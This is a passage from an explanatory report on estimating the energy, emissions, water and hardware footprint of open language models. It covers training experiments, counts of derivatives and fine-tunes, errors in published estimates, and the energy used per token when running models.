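The largest total is five times the smallest. Someone who compares BLOOM's 24.7 tonnes with another model's full life-cycle figure is mostly comparing boundaries.

*BLOOM* (2022), which introduced the model, gives the final run's share of emissions as 37 percent. Writers often quote this as its share of energy, which should be about the same because the computing took place at one site on one grid. More importantly, the 37 percent applies to the narrowest boundary, which covers only the electricity used for computing. Dividing the final run's 24.7 tonnes by 0.37 gives 67 tonnes for all the computing, not 123.8. Dividing 24.7 by 123.8 gives 20 percent, but the larger total also includes manufacturing and idle machines.

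Location affects BLOOM's figure even more than the boundary does. *LLaMA* puts BLOOM at 27 tonnes on the French grid, which then emitted 0.057 kg per kWh. To compare several models as if they had used the same data centre, it also applies the US average of 0.385 kg per kWh to all of them, which raises BLOOM to about 180 tonnes. This is a fair way to compare the models' energy use, but training BLOOM did not emit that much.

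### Experiments before the final run

Before the final run, a developer trains many smaller or shorter versions to choose settings and test ideas, and some of these runs fail. Published figures rarely include them. Research teams have now counted this work for several open models, and the final runs' share of all GPU-hours varies widely:

| Project | Final runs' share of GPU-hours | Total as a multiple of the final runs |
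|---|---|---|
| OLMo, models up to 13 billion weights | 59% | 1.7 |
| BLOOM, work on the final run's cluster | 31% | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3 | 18% | 5.6 |
| Moshi, language model component only | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Moshi, all components | under 4% | over 25 |

For OLMo, Morrison and colleagues logged 813 development runs, which used 680,000 GPU-hours and caused 159 tonnes of emissions. The final runs caused 312 tonnes, about two-thirds of the emissions from computing. The paper's abstract puts development at about 50 percent of training, meaning half as much as the final runs, but this is commonly misread as half of the total. The Olmo 3 paper repeats the mistake when it says that development has grown from about 50 percent of total compute to 82 percent. Development's share of GPU-hours doubled, from 41 percent to 82 percent.

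Kyutai's speech model Moshi is the most detailed case. López-Rauhut and colleagues obtained the logs of 3,534 training runs over nine months, plus totals for the language model on which Kyutai built Moshi. They had no record of power use, so they assumed that processors ran at 95 percent of their maximum power throughout, which makes the shares more reliable than the energy figures.

Design and tuning took 71 percent of Moshi's compute. Another 11 percent went to safety analyses and ablation studies, which remove or change one part of a model to see what it contributes. That 11 percent was about three times the compute used for the final training. Failed runs made up 42 percent of all runs but took only 10 percent of the compute, because most ended quickly. Long runs made up 13 percent of all runs and used 89 percent of the GPU-hours.

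Much of Moshi's overhead came from its novelty. Developers of ordinary language models can test an idea on a small version and use known scaling patterns to predict how a large one will behave. No such patterns existed for speech-to-speech models, so Kyutai had to run more of its experiments at full scale. The differences between Moshi's components support this explanation. Final training used 15.5 percent of the total compute for the conventional language model and 3.9 percent for the speech model's main training phase. The share was 8 to 11 percent for a text-to-speech variant that Kyutai made after working out the main design.

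The share of compute spent on experiments also depends on a laboratory's earlier work and the length of its training process. Kyutai was a new laboratory, so its logs included early research that an established one would have finished during previous projects. OLMo's low overhead may partly reflect lessons from work that its accounts leave out. A longer training process needs more experiments even when each step is familiar. In Olmo 3, experiments took 68.5 percent of the compute for the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from general text, but more than 91 percent in every later stage.

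One of those later stages, reinforcement learning, now takes substantial computation. To make a reasoning model, developers have it attempt many problems with checkable answers and reinforce whatever led to correct ones. Morrison and colleagues found that this and related steps took 17 times as much energy for the reasoning version of the larger Olmo 3 model as for the ordinary version. Writing the attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, used 87 percent of that energy. The final reasoning steps used about 6 percent as much energy as the base training. But with experiments included, reinforcement learning took 17 percent of the project's GPU-hours, so an account that covers only the base training run misses a growing part of the work.

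### Water, hardware and metals

The totals for the OLMo, Olmo 3 and Moshi projects, experiments included, show that carbon, water and energy do not rise together:

| Project | Electricity (GWh) | Emissions (tCO2e) | Water consumed (million litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1.4 | 493 | 2.8 |
| Olmo 3 | 12.3 | 4,251 | 15.9 |
| Moshi | 5 | 319 | 19 |

Olmo 3's emissions are about five times OLMo's after the 1.74 multiplier is applied to the OLMo figures, which omit non-processor equipment. Without that adjustment, the ratio is more than eight. Kyutai's emissions are low because French electricity is low-carbon, even though Moshi used several times as much electricity as OLMo.

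Almost all the water in the table evaporated at power stations. OLMo's data centres used sealed cooling systems that consumed no water on site, but generating each kilowatt-hour consumed an estimated 1.29 litres at the power stations supplying the Texas cluster and 3.10 litres at those supplying the Iowa cluster. The one model that the team trained in Iowa accounted for 892,000 of the 1.9 million litres that OLMo's final runs consumed.

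Moshi's figure of 19 million litres of water is uncertain. It implies 3.8 litres per kWh, while Léobet and colleagues use 0.86 for French power generation, which would reduce the total to about 4 million litres. One likely reason for the difference is how much reservoir evaporation each method assigns to hydropower. Meta published no water figure for Llama 3, but Raza and colleagues estimate 10 to 23 million litres, using a generic range of 1.8 to 4.0 litres per kWh.

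Making the hardware adds emissions that analysts must estimate from partial data. The OLMo team assumed 463 kg for each H100, including its share of the server, and spread it over four years of constant use to get 0.013 kg per GPU-hour. Léobet and colleagues used Nvidia's limited-scope figure of 164 kg per processor and added 1,400 kg for the rest of a four-processor server, for a total of 514 kg per processor, close to the OLMo assumption.

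The larger disagreement is over how to spread these emissions. López-Rauhut and colleagues also assume a four-year life but expect machines to be busy only 60 percent of the time, which raises the hourly rate by two-thirds for the same hardware. Morand and colleagues' estimate of manufacturing emissions for GPT-4 works out to 0.058 kg per GPU-hour, more than four times the OLMo rate. Across 234 models, they attribute between 12 and 58 percent of training emissions to hardware, with a median of 23 percent. The share for Olmo 3 is only 4 percent.

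Hardware accounts for nearly all the metal use. Analysts measure it in kilograms of antimony equivalent, a unit that weights each metal by its scarcity. Moshi's total was 8 kg, about as much as 6,566 smartphones. Power supplies were the largest source, ahead of memory and graphics processors, because each server has six of them. An estimate that covers only the main chip therefore misses most of the metals. The OLMo study counted only the rare earths in the chip and found a negligible effect.

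### What recent releases disclose

Among open models released in 2025, Olmo 3 has the most complete account of its footprint, broken down by training stage. Meta published location-based emissions for Llama 4, and Lucie 7B has a full life-cycle assessment of its pretraining. The Allen Institute also metered the energy use of its OlmoEarth models, which analyse satellite images. *OlmoEarth* (2025) reports 4,307 kWh for training and an impact estimate that is a lower bound because it excludes manufacturing and transport.

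Other major releases disclose less about training. OpenAI reported 2.1 million GPU-hours for training gpt-oss-120b, but no energy or emissions. The 2025 technical reports for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 give none of these figures. Outsiders can estimate gpt-oss-120b's footprint with the GPU-hours method, but for the other two they have to start from the number of operations.

Raza and colleagues checked ten releases on Hugging Face in 2026. They found GPU-hours and emissions reported for four of the five base models, energy for one and water for none. They found none of these figures reported for the five derivatives.

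### Common errors

People often use a chip's rated power in place of its actual power. Pretraining the largest OlmoEarth model took 5,240 GPU-hours and 1,933 kWh, an average of about 370 watts per processor. Each processor was rated at 1,000 watts, so using the rated power would have overstated the energy nearly threefold. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the processors that updated the model drew only 130 to 220 watts, against a rating of 700, because they spent about three-quarters of the time waiting for new attempts to train on.

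Another error is to treat the final run as the whole project. Meta's 2,290 tonnes for Llama 3 cover only the final runs. If the ratio of experiments to final runs was the same as OLMo's, the project total would be about 3,900 tonnes, and with Olmo 3's ratio it would be about 13,000. Neither ratio was measured at Meta, and experiments for one Llama generation also help the next. Still, the range shows that the full footprint of development can't be reliably inferred from the published figure.

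Some estimates also use the carbon intensity of the wrong grid. The Olmo 3 team generated training data on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, but estimated emissions of 675 tonnes for that work using the carbon intensity and PUE of the Texas cluster.

People sometimes take a market-based figure of zero, like Meta's for Llama 4, to mean no emissions. A ranking that used this figure would give Llama 4 a smaller footprint than Lucie 7B, which has a footprint of 21 tonnes.

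## Counting fine-tunes, copies and duplicated work

Meta's emissions figure of 2,290 tonnes for Llama 3 excludes the derivatives other people have since made. To estimate their emissions, an analyst must multiply the number of derivatives by the emissions from each, and both numbers are uncertain. Raza and colleagues count 146 Llama 3 derivatives in their paper, but their conference slides give more than 50,000.

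### Building a lineage count

A count starts with a dated list of repositories, the pages where people publish a model's files. The date matters because Hugging Face grows quickly. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) retrieved 2,556,240 model records on 3 February 2026. *Spanner* (2026), which proposes a way to judge from weights alone how closely two models are related, reports that the site listed 3,265,679 by 23 November. That is about 2,400 new repositories a day. Only 441,895 of the November models had the text-generation tag.

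The analyst then links each model to its parent. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, uses the field in which uploaders name the base model. *Identifying Disruptive Models* takes the same information from the model's tags, then searches other metadata for links the tags omit. Neither method can find a parent that the uploader never recorded. Comparing weights could help in those cases.

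Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tuning links among 1.86 million models, so only about one model in ten had a recorded fine-tuning parent. In 40,922 of those links, the parent was itself a fine-tune. An analyst who counts only the direct children of base models would miss about a fifth of the recorded fine-tunes. Most families have one popular parent with many direct children and span few generations, but a few chains run to nearly 40. The study also treats each size of a model as a separate base, so an analyst counting Llama 3 fine-tunes has to add together the families of its two sizes.

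*ZipLLM* (2025), a study of how to store models in less space, compared digital fingerprints of 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face and found that about 1.18 million were exact duplicates. More than 500,000 repositories, roughly a third, contained at least one duplicate. *Hugging Carbon* removed mirrors and duplicates from its list of popular models, reducing the list from 6,638 repositories to 5,227. It also excluded quantized versions because making them involves no new training run.

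Deleting a copy of a model from the family tree also cuts off the models derived from that copy. Many people fine-tune a copy published by Unsloth, a community account that repackages models for easier training. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 report in which Hugging Face ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives. An analyst who deletes an Unsloth copy has to reconnect its derivatives to the original model.

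The remaining models need sorting by how they were made, because the computing differs so much:

| Type of repository | New computing | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | None | Remove it and reconnect its children |
| Quantized version | Minutes to hours | Small fixed cost |
| Merge | Arithmetic on existing weights | Small fixed cost |
| Adapter | At least half as much per token as a full fine-tune | Tokens × model size, reduced by up to half |
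| Full fine-tune | Every weight updated | Tokens × model size |
| Distilled model | Running the teacher and training the student | Separate estimate |

Hugging Face's labels don't fully support this sorting. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the fine-tune label covers distillation and reinforcement learning as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

Types of derivative differ in how much new training they involve. Of the five derivatives that Raza and colleagues checked for environmental data, three are quantized versions and one is a re-upload of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, so these four had little or no new training to report. Only the fifth, which the company Gradient adapted to handle longer texts, is a fine-tune.

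Counts of derivatives for the same model family can differ greatly. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models have more than 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face counted 151,448. Part of the gap may come from whether a count includes the descendants of repackaged copies.

Some analysts also exclude models with few downloads. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts a derivative as a meaningful fine-tune only if it has more than 5 downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, required 200, which left 851,000 of 1.88 million models. Such thresholds make sense for studying adoption but not for estimating emissions, since training a model uses the same electricity whether or not anyone downloads it.

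### What a fine-tune costs next to pretraining

The energy used in fine-tuning depends mainly on how much text the model processes. Wang, Na and colleagues (*Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT*, 2023) pretrained BERT, a small language model that Google introduced in 2018, and fine-tuned it on eight datasets using the same machine. They measured energy with software and corrected the readings using a physical meter, which read about 6 percent higher. Pretraining took 368 kWh. Fine-tuning took 0.008 kWh on the smallest dataset, with 6,000 examples, and 0.94 kWh on the largest, with 433,000. Pretraining therefore used as much energy as 400 to 45,000 fine-tuning runs, depending on the dataset.

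Distillation, in this case training a smaller version of BERT on the original's outputs, took 188 kWh, about half as much as pretraining and 200 times as much as the largest fine-tune. If a few distilled models are labeled as fine-tunes, they could account for more energy than hundreds of ordinary ones.

The gap between pretraining and fine-tuning is wider for Llama 3, because Meta pretrained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Suppose someone fine-tunes the 8-billion version on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times. That makes 150 million tokens, or one hundred-thousandth of the pretraining text. The standard approximation gives

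6 × 8 billion × 150 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which takes an H100 about 7.5 hours at 27 percent of its peak speed. The same job on the 70-billion version takes about 65 hours. To use 500 GPU-hours on the smaller model, the person would need to process about 10 billion tokens.

Adapters save less energy than people often assume. The most common type, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to a layer's original weights. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) works out the arithmetic. In full fine-tuning, the computer does three multiplications of about equal size for each layer. They produce the layer's output, pass the error signal back, and calculate how to change the weights. The cost is roughly

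3 × N × d_out × d_in,

where N is the number of inputs and the two d terms are the widths of the layer's output and input. LoRA skips the last multiplication and adds a small cost for its own matrices:

2 × N × d_out × d_in + 3 × N × d × r,

where d is the layer width and r, the rank, is the width of the narrow matrices. For a layer 4,096 wide and a rank of 16, LoRA does about 67 percent of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning.

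Real adapters have somewhat higher ranks, but the result barely changes. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) examined the configuration files of public adapters for seven popular base models and found a median rank of 64 for a model with 32 billion weights, still far below the width of the layers. LoRA mainly saves memory. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) estimates that a LoRA update takes between half and all of the computation of a full update, even though the paper's adapters had less than 0.5 percent as many weights as the model.

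This weakens two assumptions in published estimates. *Hugging Carbon* leaves adapters out of its figures for image and multimodal models because it assumes they take several orders of magnitude less computing than pretraining or full fine-tuning. The assumption holds for pretraining, but on the same data an adapter takes at least half as much computing as a full fine-tune. Raza and colleagues assign 1 GPU-hour to a LoRA adapter and 500 to a full fine-tune. The method can account for at most a factor of two, so the rest of that 500-fold difference has to come from more data or a larger model.

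The footprint of adapter training also depends on its length. *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2026) trained adapters across several machines, each of which kept its own data and shared only its updates. Raising the number of training steps between exchanges from 10 to 100 increased energy use six- to eightfold, and the number of steps explained 85 to 91 percent of the variation in energy. A long run on a small model can emit more than a short run on a large one. The longer runs emitted between 0.53 and 3.12 kg for a model with 360 million weights, depending on the hardware and test site, while Raza and colleagues calculate 0.70 kg for a four-hour adapter run on the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, 22 times as many.

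### Hugging Carbon's total

*Hugging Carbon* estimates that training 5,227 models, each with more than 5,000 downloads, had emitted about 60,000 tCO2e by August 2025, plus or minus 24,000. Fine-tuned models accounted for about 4,000 tonnes (7 percent). They averaged 8 tonnes each, compared with 12 for the others, which implies that only about 500 of the models were fine-tunes.

A few very large training runs account for much of the total. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is 8,176 tonnes, or about 14 percent of the total for all 5,227 models.

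The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract hardware, training time and other details from model cards, technical reports and project websites. Five people checked a sample. The researchers then sorted the models into three tiers by how much their developers had disclosed. The repository counts below add up to 6,638, so they predate the removal of duplicates.

| Tier | What developers disclosed | Repositories | Share of emissions | Assumed error |
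|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware and training time, or other detailed data | 742 | 33% | 10% |
| 2 | Enough to estimate operations, but not hardware and time | 2,623 | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | Number of weights, or nothing usable | 3,273 | 7% | 120% |

The overall uncertainty of 40 percent is an average of the three errors, weighted by each tier's share of emissions, although the weights give about 45 percent. Tier 2 contributes most of the uncertainty. If the developers of tier 2 models published their GPU-hours and hardware, the total would become much more precise, even without new information about the 3,273 models in tier 3.

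The size-only method used in tier 3 is less accurate than the paper's "factor of two" summary suggests. In the test on models with known emissions, its median relative error was 0.99, about the same as the error of 1 from guessing zero tonnes for every model. At the 90th percentile the error was 1.92, so an estimate could be nearly three times the true value. These errors have little effect on the overall total but could matter more for the 4,000 tonnes from fine-tuned models if many of them are in tier 3.

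The range of plus or minus 24,000 tonnes covers errors in the estimates but not the activities left out. *Hugging Carbon* counts the computing used to produce the released version of each model. It excludes experiments and failed runs, hardware manufacture, closed models and all use after training. It also excludes models with fewer than 5,000 downloads, which make up more than 99 percent of the repositories on the site. The paper describes its result as a conservative lower bound for open models.

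### An error in the emissions per operation

*Hugging Carbon* also reports average training emissions of 0.14 tonnes per 10¹⁸ operations for base and other independently trained models, and 0.23 tonnes for fine-tuned ones. These figures are almost certainly in the wrong unit.

The paper's hardware data provide a check. An A100 processor draws 400 watts and performs up to 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10¹⁸ operations take about 3,200 seconds and use 0.36 kWh. At the global average carbon intensity of 0.445 kg per kWh, that emits 0.16 kg. The paper's more realistic speed of 35 percent of peak and its allowances for other equipment and cooling raise the result to about 0.65 kg, which is still less than 1/200 of 0.14 tonnes.

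Llama 3 70B leads to the same conclusion. Its training took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 0.14 tonnes per 10¹⁸ operations, it would have emitted about 880,000 tonnes, nearly 15 times the paper's total for all 5,227 models. At 0.14 kg, it would have emitted 880 tonnes, close to the paper's own estimate of 1,010. The paper's figures for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, work out to 1.8 kg per 10¹⁸ operations. That is higher because the hardware was older, but it is still far below 0.14 tonnes (140 kg).

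The most likely explanation is that someone wrote tonnes instead of kilograms. A few models with badly misrecorded operation counts could also have inflated the average. The 60,000-tonne total seems unaffected, since the paper's estimates for individual models are mostly close to what developers disclosed. But anyone who multiplies 0.14 tonnes by a model's operations will overstate its emissions about a thousandfold.

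If both averages have the same error, the comparison still holds, and fine-tuning emits about 60 percent more per operation than training from scratch. The researchers attribute this to the smaller, less efficient machines used for fine-tuning.

### Do derivatives outweigh the base model?

Raza and colleagues reach a very different conclusion about fine-tuning. They write that Llama 3's derivatives used, in total, 0.5 to 3 times as much computing as base training, which took 7.7 million GPU-hours. They base this on 146 documented derivatives at 1 to 500 GPU-hours each.

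These inputs cannot produce that result. If all 146 derivatives used the maximum, the total would be

146 × 500 = 73,000 GPU-hours,

which is less than 1 percent of 7.7 million. Reaching half of base training would take 7,700 derivatives at the maximum, and reaching three times would take 46,200.

The count of 146 is also for a different model. It is the number of derivatives in the granite-3.1 family, which Laufer and colleagues mapped. Most of the models derived directly from that base model are quantized versions, which needed no training.

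The conference slides raise the number of derivatives from 146 to more than 50,000 and lower the bottom of the range to 0.3 times base training. This makes the claim possible, but the upper end of 3 times remains implausible. It would require the 50,000 derivatives to average about 460 GPU-hours each, close to the assumed maximum for a full fine-tune, even though many are quantized versions that take minutes or hours. The lower end would require an average of 46 GPU-hours.

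The 50,000 figure may also be too high. Hugging Face's August 2026 report says that Qwen has 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama, which implies about 32,000 for all Llama generations combined.

A hypothetical mix shows which derivatives matter most. The numbers in this table are assumptions, chosen to add up to 50,000:

| Type | Number | GPU-hours each | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized versions and merges | 25,000 | 0.5 | 12,500 |
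| Adapters | 20,000 | 4 | 80,000 |
| Full fine-tunes | 5,000 | 100 | 500,000 |
| All | 50,000 | 12 on average | 592,500 |

The total is about 8 percent of base training, and full fine-tunes account for 84 percent of it. If each full fine-tune took 500 GPU-hours, the total would rise to 34 percent. Halving or doubling the number of quantized versions would barely change the total.

One good argument for a higher multiplier is that some derivatives use far more than 500 GPU-hours. Meta made Code Llama, a series of programming models, by continuing Llama 2's training on code. It disclosed 65 tonnes for the series, about 12 percent of the 539 tonnes it reported for Llama 2. *Hugging Carbon* reports an average of 8 tonnes for popular fine-tuned models, which also suggests some heavy training. At Meta's rate for Llama 3 of about 0.3 kg per GPU-hour, that is about 27,000 GPU-hours.

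Roughly 500 of the most downloaded fine-tunes on the whole site, many of them probably made by companies, emitted 4,000 tonnes in total, or about 8 tonnes each. The models trained from scratch emitted 56,000 tonnes, so among popular models fine-tuning added about 7%. If 146 derivatives of Llama 3 each emitted 8 tonnes, they would reach half of Meta's figure, but that average may not apply to them.

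Unreleased runs complicate the comparison further. Someone who publishes one adapter may have trained ten to find good settings, but the count includes only the published one. Meta's figure of 7.7 million GPU-hours also excludes its experiments, so a fair comparison would have to include unreleased runs on both sides.

### How much the uncounted models could add

The multiplier of 0.07 does not cover the millions of models with fewer than 5,000 downloads. As a simple lower bound, a million derivatives would add 700 tonnes if each emitted 0.70 kg, the figure for the four-hour adapter run. As an upper bound, they would add 149,000 tonnes if each emitted 149 kg, which is 500 GPU-hours at Meta's emissions rate. That is two and a half times *Hugging Carbon*'s total.

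Laufer and colleagues found only 191,072 models with a recorded fine-tuning parent, so a million is a generous figure for that group. For 191,072 models, the same two per-model footprints give totals of 130 and 28,000 tonnes. But the count omits adapters and models with no recorded parent, and the site has grown by three-quarters since the count was made.

A typical derivative's emissions are closer to the low end of the range. Longpre and colleagues found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had only 406 million weights. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on 150 million tokens, as in the earlier example, would emit about 2 kg, so a million such jobs would add about 2,000 tonnes.

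A few heavy runs can dominate the average. If 1 percent of a million derivatives emitted 8 tonnes each, they would add 80,000 tonnes, far more than the other 99 percent. The uncounted derivatives would have to emit 24,000 tonnes to bring fine-tuning to half the emissions of the models trained from scratch. For a million models, that is 24 kg each, or about 80 GPU-hours, which seems high for a typical derivative but is possible as an average.

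The most useful new data would therefore be a random sample of derivatives, with extra sampling of the largest models. For each one, the analyst needs the number of tokens it trained on. *Hugging Carbon* reconstructs this from the training settings:

tokens = steps × processors × batch size per processor × gradient accumulation × average sequence length

Gradient accumulation is the number of batches each processor handles before the model updates its weights. Training software often writes several settings like this one into the model card automatically. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30 percent of derivatives had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated", so researchers could estimate the computing for many derivatives without contacting their makers. The sample would underrepresent people who delete the automatic text, and researchers still would not know how many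 runs failed.

Hugging Face's emissions field is less useful at the moment. Only 2,422 of 2.1 million repositories had filled it in when *Hugging Carbon* collected its data, and some of the entries are wrong. The entry for one text-moderation model is 0.04 grams, about what a single processor emits in one second of computing. The documentation for one of Nvidia's 7-billion-weight models lists 5,380 tonnes, nearly ten times the estimate for GPT-3.

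Samples of public repositories miss derivatives that companies keep private. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* cites one system on which customers had deployed more than a thousand adapters for one model in one region. Cloud companies that sell fine-tuning could fill part of this gap by publishing the total GPU-hours they bill for it.

### Useful variation and duplicated work

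A large number of derivatives isn't in itself evidence of waste. A hospital and a law firm may fine-tune the same base model on different documents because each needs a different result. Researchers may repeat a run with a different random starting point to check whether a finding holds. A second run duplicates work only when its users could have got everything it gives them from the first.

The best measurements of redundancy are of files, so they are of little use for estimating how much training was repeated. The 1.18 million duplicate files that *ZipLLM* found take up nearly a petabyte of storage, but copying a file doesn't repeat the computing that produced it. *ZipLLM* also found partly identical files, such as checkpoints saved at different points in one training run. An analyst should count such checkpoints as one run, even if they are in separate repositories.

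An earlier study, *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility* (2024), found much less duplication. Identical layers took up only 5.72 percent of the storage in its sample of 900 models. The small sample probably explains much of the difference, because a copy shows up as a duplicate only if the sample also includes the original.

Copies can even prevent duplicated work, because thousands of people can download one volunteer's quantized version instead of converting the model themselves. Longpre and colleagues found that three communities that specialise in repackaging models accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads.

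There is weak evidence that many fine-tunes resemble one another. Laufer and colleagues compared the metadata of related models and found that two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent. This could mean that people often make the same changes, such as adapting a multilingual model to English. But metadata covers details such as licence, language and task, so two English chat models can have nearly identical metadata and very different training data.

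Raza and colleagues suggest that avoiding redundant derivatives could save 15 to 30 percent of computing if makers could look up existing models and their footprints before training, and 30 to 50 percent if doing so became normal practice. They compare the larger saving to the effect of reproducibility checklists at conferences, but both ranges are assumptions, as they did not measure how many derivatives are redundant. In the hypothetical mix above, savings of 15 to 50 percent would equal 1 to 4 percent of Llama 3's base training.

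Separate pretraining of similar base models could waste far more. Avoiding one run the size of Llama 3's would save as much in emissions as avoiding about 3.3 million adapter runs at 0.70 kg each, which is about one for every model on Hugging Face in November 2026. If a tenth of the 56,000 tonnes that *Hugging Carbon* attributes to independently trained models came from runs that duplicated an existing model, the waste would be 5,600 tonnes, more than all the popular fine-tunes emitted.

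None of these studies measures that share, and it would be hard to define because two models of the same size may score about the same on standard tests but differ in ways that matter to users. Researchers can use OLMo to study how training text affects a model's behaviour because the Allen Institute published its training data, which Meta did not do for Llama 3. The developers of Lucie 7B wanted a model with much more French in its training data. A researcher could match models released within a few months of each other on size, language, licence and test scores, then ask users of each whether the other would have served them as well. This would give a rough upper limit on duplicated pretraining, since some pairs that are interchangeable to users would still differ in what researchers can learn from them.

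## Estimating the energy of running open models

The energy needed to run a model equals the amount of use multiplied by the energy per unit of use. For example, a billion requests at 0.3 watt-hours each take 300 megawatt-hours. For an open model such as Llama 3, analysts have to estimate both.

### Measuring how much people use a model

Most studies of open models use download counts from Hugging Face, because the site publishes them. By March 2026, Llama models had 476 million downloads and Qwen models had 942 million, according to *The ATOM Report*. These totals include every request for a model's files.

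One download can represent a large deployment. A bank can download Llama 3 once, copy it to hundreds of servers and answer customers' questions for a year without contacting Hugging Face again. Cloud companies also keep their own copies, so a service with thousands of customers may appear as a single download. Hugging Face's count also excludes people who get the model from another site, such as ModelScope.

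Many other downloads lead to almost no use. Software teams run automated tests whenever someone changes their code, and a test may download a model, generate a few words with it and then delete it. Longpre and colleagues cite the tests for vLLM, a popular program for serving models, which repeatedly download OPT-125M, a tiny model that few people otherwise use. Automated traffic inflates the counts of small models most, and models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*.

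Researchers can filter out some of this traffic. Longpre and colleagues count one download per user per day, and in some analyses ignore downloads of any model more than a year old. The age filter removes many automated requests, but for Llama 3 it would also discard every download after April 2025, including those by people who still run the model. Even with both filters, download counts don't show how much the bank uses its single copy.

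Companies that host models or route requests to them can count tokens, which relate much more closely to energy use. OpenRouter routes developers' requests to models at many hosts. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of its traffic and reported that it reached more than 5 million developers and 60 hosts. But these data cover only OpenRouter's own customers. Longpre and colleagues found that they include a limited range of models and users and are skewed towards models that developers cannot easily access elsewhere.

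Downloads and token counts can give opposite impressions of how much a model is used. In January 2026, Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter was zero, down from 37 percent a year earlier, although many people were still downloading Llama. Part of the drop arises because the OpenRouter data in *The ATOM Report* covers only the ten most-used open models each month, so a model in eleventh place counts as zero. Small models are also easy to run without a host, so their users have less need for a router.

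Open models' share of tokens also varies between routers. According to Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026), a press release from a Swedish hosting company, open models handled 29 percent of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway in June 2026 but about 69 percent on OpenRouter. Neither share applies to AI use as a whole.

Surveys could reach people who run models at home, but few of them would know how many tokens they had used. Hardware counts provide an upper limit. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, cites a Gartner forecast that data centres will use 565 TWh in 2026, with servers designed for AI using 31 percent, or about 175 TWh. That figure covers training as well as use and does not separate open models from closed ones. The tokens that hosts and routers report are therefore a minimum for a model's use, and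 an analyst must estimate the rest.

### What determines the energy per token

To generate each token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, explains that sharing a server saves so much energy because the server reads the weights only once per step, however many conversations it is working on. If it is generating text for 32 people, each accounts for one thirty-second of the reading, while a lone user accounts for all of it. Engineers call this batching, and the number of requests handled together is the batch size.

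Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 generative models on Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 processors. Larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 open models on six kinds of machine. Across seven model set-ups on a server with eight H100s, serving one request at a time took on average 6.6 times as much energy per token as running at full load, with a range from 2.9 to 18.5. With one request at a time, the server generated tokens 11 times more slowly but drew only about a third less power.

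Batching also explains why some published figures for open models look so high. AI Energy Score, a public rating scheme, measured an average of 1.72 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that tests like this one leave out batching and other standard techniques, and so overstate the energy use of large services by 4 to 20 times. The 1.72 Wh figure may still be about right for a small firm with few users.

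**Idle time.** A processor draws power while it waits for requests. Berget AI measured 236 watts for an idle B300, one of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, over seven days in production, which is 5.7 kWh a day. If a firm reserves a B300 for a service that gets 1,000 short requests a day, waiting adds almost 6 Wh to each request, about 20 times the 0.3 Wh that processing the request might take. With a million requests a day, waiting would add less than 0.006 Wh to each.

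Most benchmarks keep the processor busy, so they leave out idle time, and many count only the processor's electricity. Bahi multiplies such figures by 1.72 to allow for the rest of the server and the building. The factor comes from Google, whose total energy for serving a request, including idle machines, was 1.72 times what its active AI chips used. A small host with little traffic at night would probably need a higher factor.

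**Model size.** Larger models use more energy per token, but energy rises more slowly than the number of weights. On H100s, *TokenPowerBench* (2025) records a 7.3-fold increase in energy per token between Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 70 billion weights. The paper describes energy as rising faster than size, but this increase is much smaller than the 70-fold increase in weights. The choice of serving software changed energy per token by 25 to 40 percent.

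A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, uses only some of its weights, called the active weights, for each token. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, used 3.56 times less energy per token than an ordinary Qwen 3 model with 32 billion. But inactive weights still take up memory, and a version with 235 billion weights, 22 billion of them active, used more energy than the ordinary model because it had to be spread over several processors. The number of active weights is therefore a reasonable first guide to energy use if the whole model fits on one or two processors.

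**Quantization.** Across 28 pairs of models on fully loaded machines, Yang and Armour found that 8-bit versions used 27 percent less energy than 16-bit ones, with no measurable drop in test scores. Chung and colleagues found that the saving depends on load. With batches of 65 to 256, the 8-bit versions used a median of 11 percent less energy, but with batches of 8 to 16 they used 30 percent more, because the extra conversion steps outweighed the gain.

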